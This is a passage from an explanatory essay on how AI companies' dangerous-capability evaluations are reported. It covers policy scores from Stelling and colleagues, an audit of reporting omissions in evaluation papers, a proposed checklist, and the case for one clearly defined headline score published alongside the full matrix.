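Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria. One criterion was whether a company justifies that its elicitation methods are thorough enough to match realistic attackers. OpenAI scored 90 per cent, Anthropic and Microsoft 75 per cent, and five companies zero. Another was whether a company explains how later improvements, such as fine-tuning and better scaffolds, affect its assessments. Seven companies scored 10 per cent or less.

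The policies are more specific about who decides than about which results would determine the decision. Six companies scored 75 per cent on their procedures for approving development and release, while eight scored 10 per cent or less on numerical risk thresholds. Many thresholds use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. A precise summary score is of limited use to these companies because they have no number to compare it with. The assessment measures written commitments, not practice, and it predates Anthropic's 2026 policy.

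### What published studies leave out

Readers can interpret a score only if they know how the evaluators obtained it. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Among studies of models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2 per cent of full texts and 2.2 per cent of abstracts disclosed whether it was on. Only 18.4 per cent of full texts gave the evaluation date. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

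These papers seldom concern dangerous capabilities, and developers' own reports may be more complete. But the same omissions would do more harm in a safety evaluation, because readers could mistake a low score from a model with its reasoning switched off for a safe result. Small losses can also add up. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine features of an evaluation each reduce performance to 95 per cent of its potential, and their effects multiply, only 63 per cent remains. In reality the features interact, so this figure is an illustration rather than an estimate.

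A proposed 13-item reporting checklist covers the model version and the test conditions. When comparing elicitation methods, evaluators would also have to state how many methods they tried, how they chose the one they reported, and which attackers could use it.

### The case for one number

A decision to release a model is yes or no, so someone always has to combine the evidence. If a developer sets a threshold for a numerical score in advance, outsiders can check whether it followed its rule. Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments make it hard to predict companies' decisions or tell whether they kept their promises. A long profile has a similar weakness, because a developer can emphasise whichever entry supports its preferred decision.

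Comparison is also easier with a single series of scores. A government cannot easily tell whether hacking ability has doubled in a year from four series that grew at different rates. Most of the public will not study a score matrix, and journalists given one will probably choose a number from it themselves.

These are good reasons to publish a headline number, but it should be clearly defined and published with the full matrix of scores. For a safeguard decision, the most useful headline number is the highest score that a specified kind of attacker could probably obtain, checked on tasks that were not used to choose the elicitation method. For the three invented models, these scores are 54, 44 and 24 if attackers can only query the model, and 54, 56 and 90 if they can also steer and fine-tune it. Each decision then uses one number per model, and readers can see from the matrix that Z's danger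 depends on whether attackers can train it.
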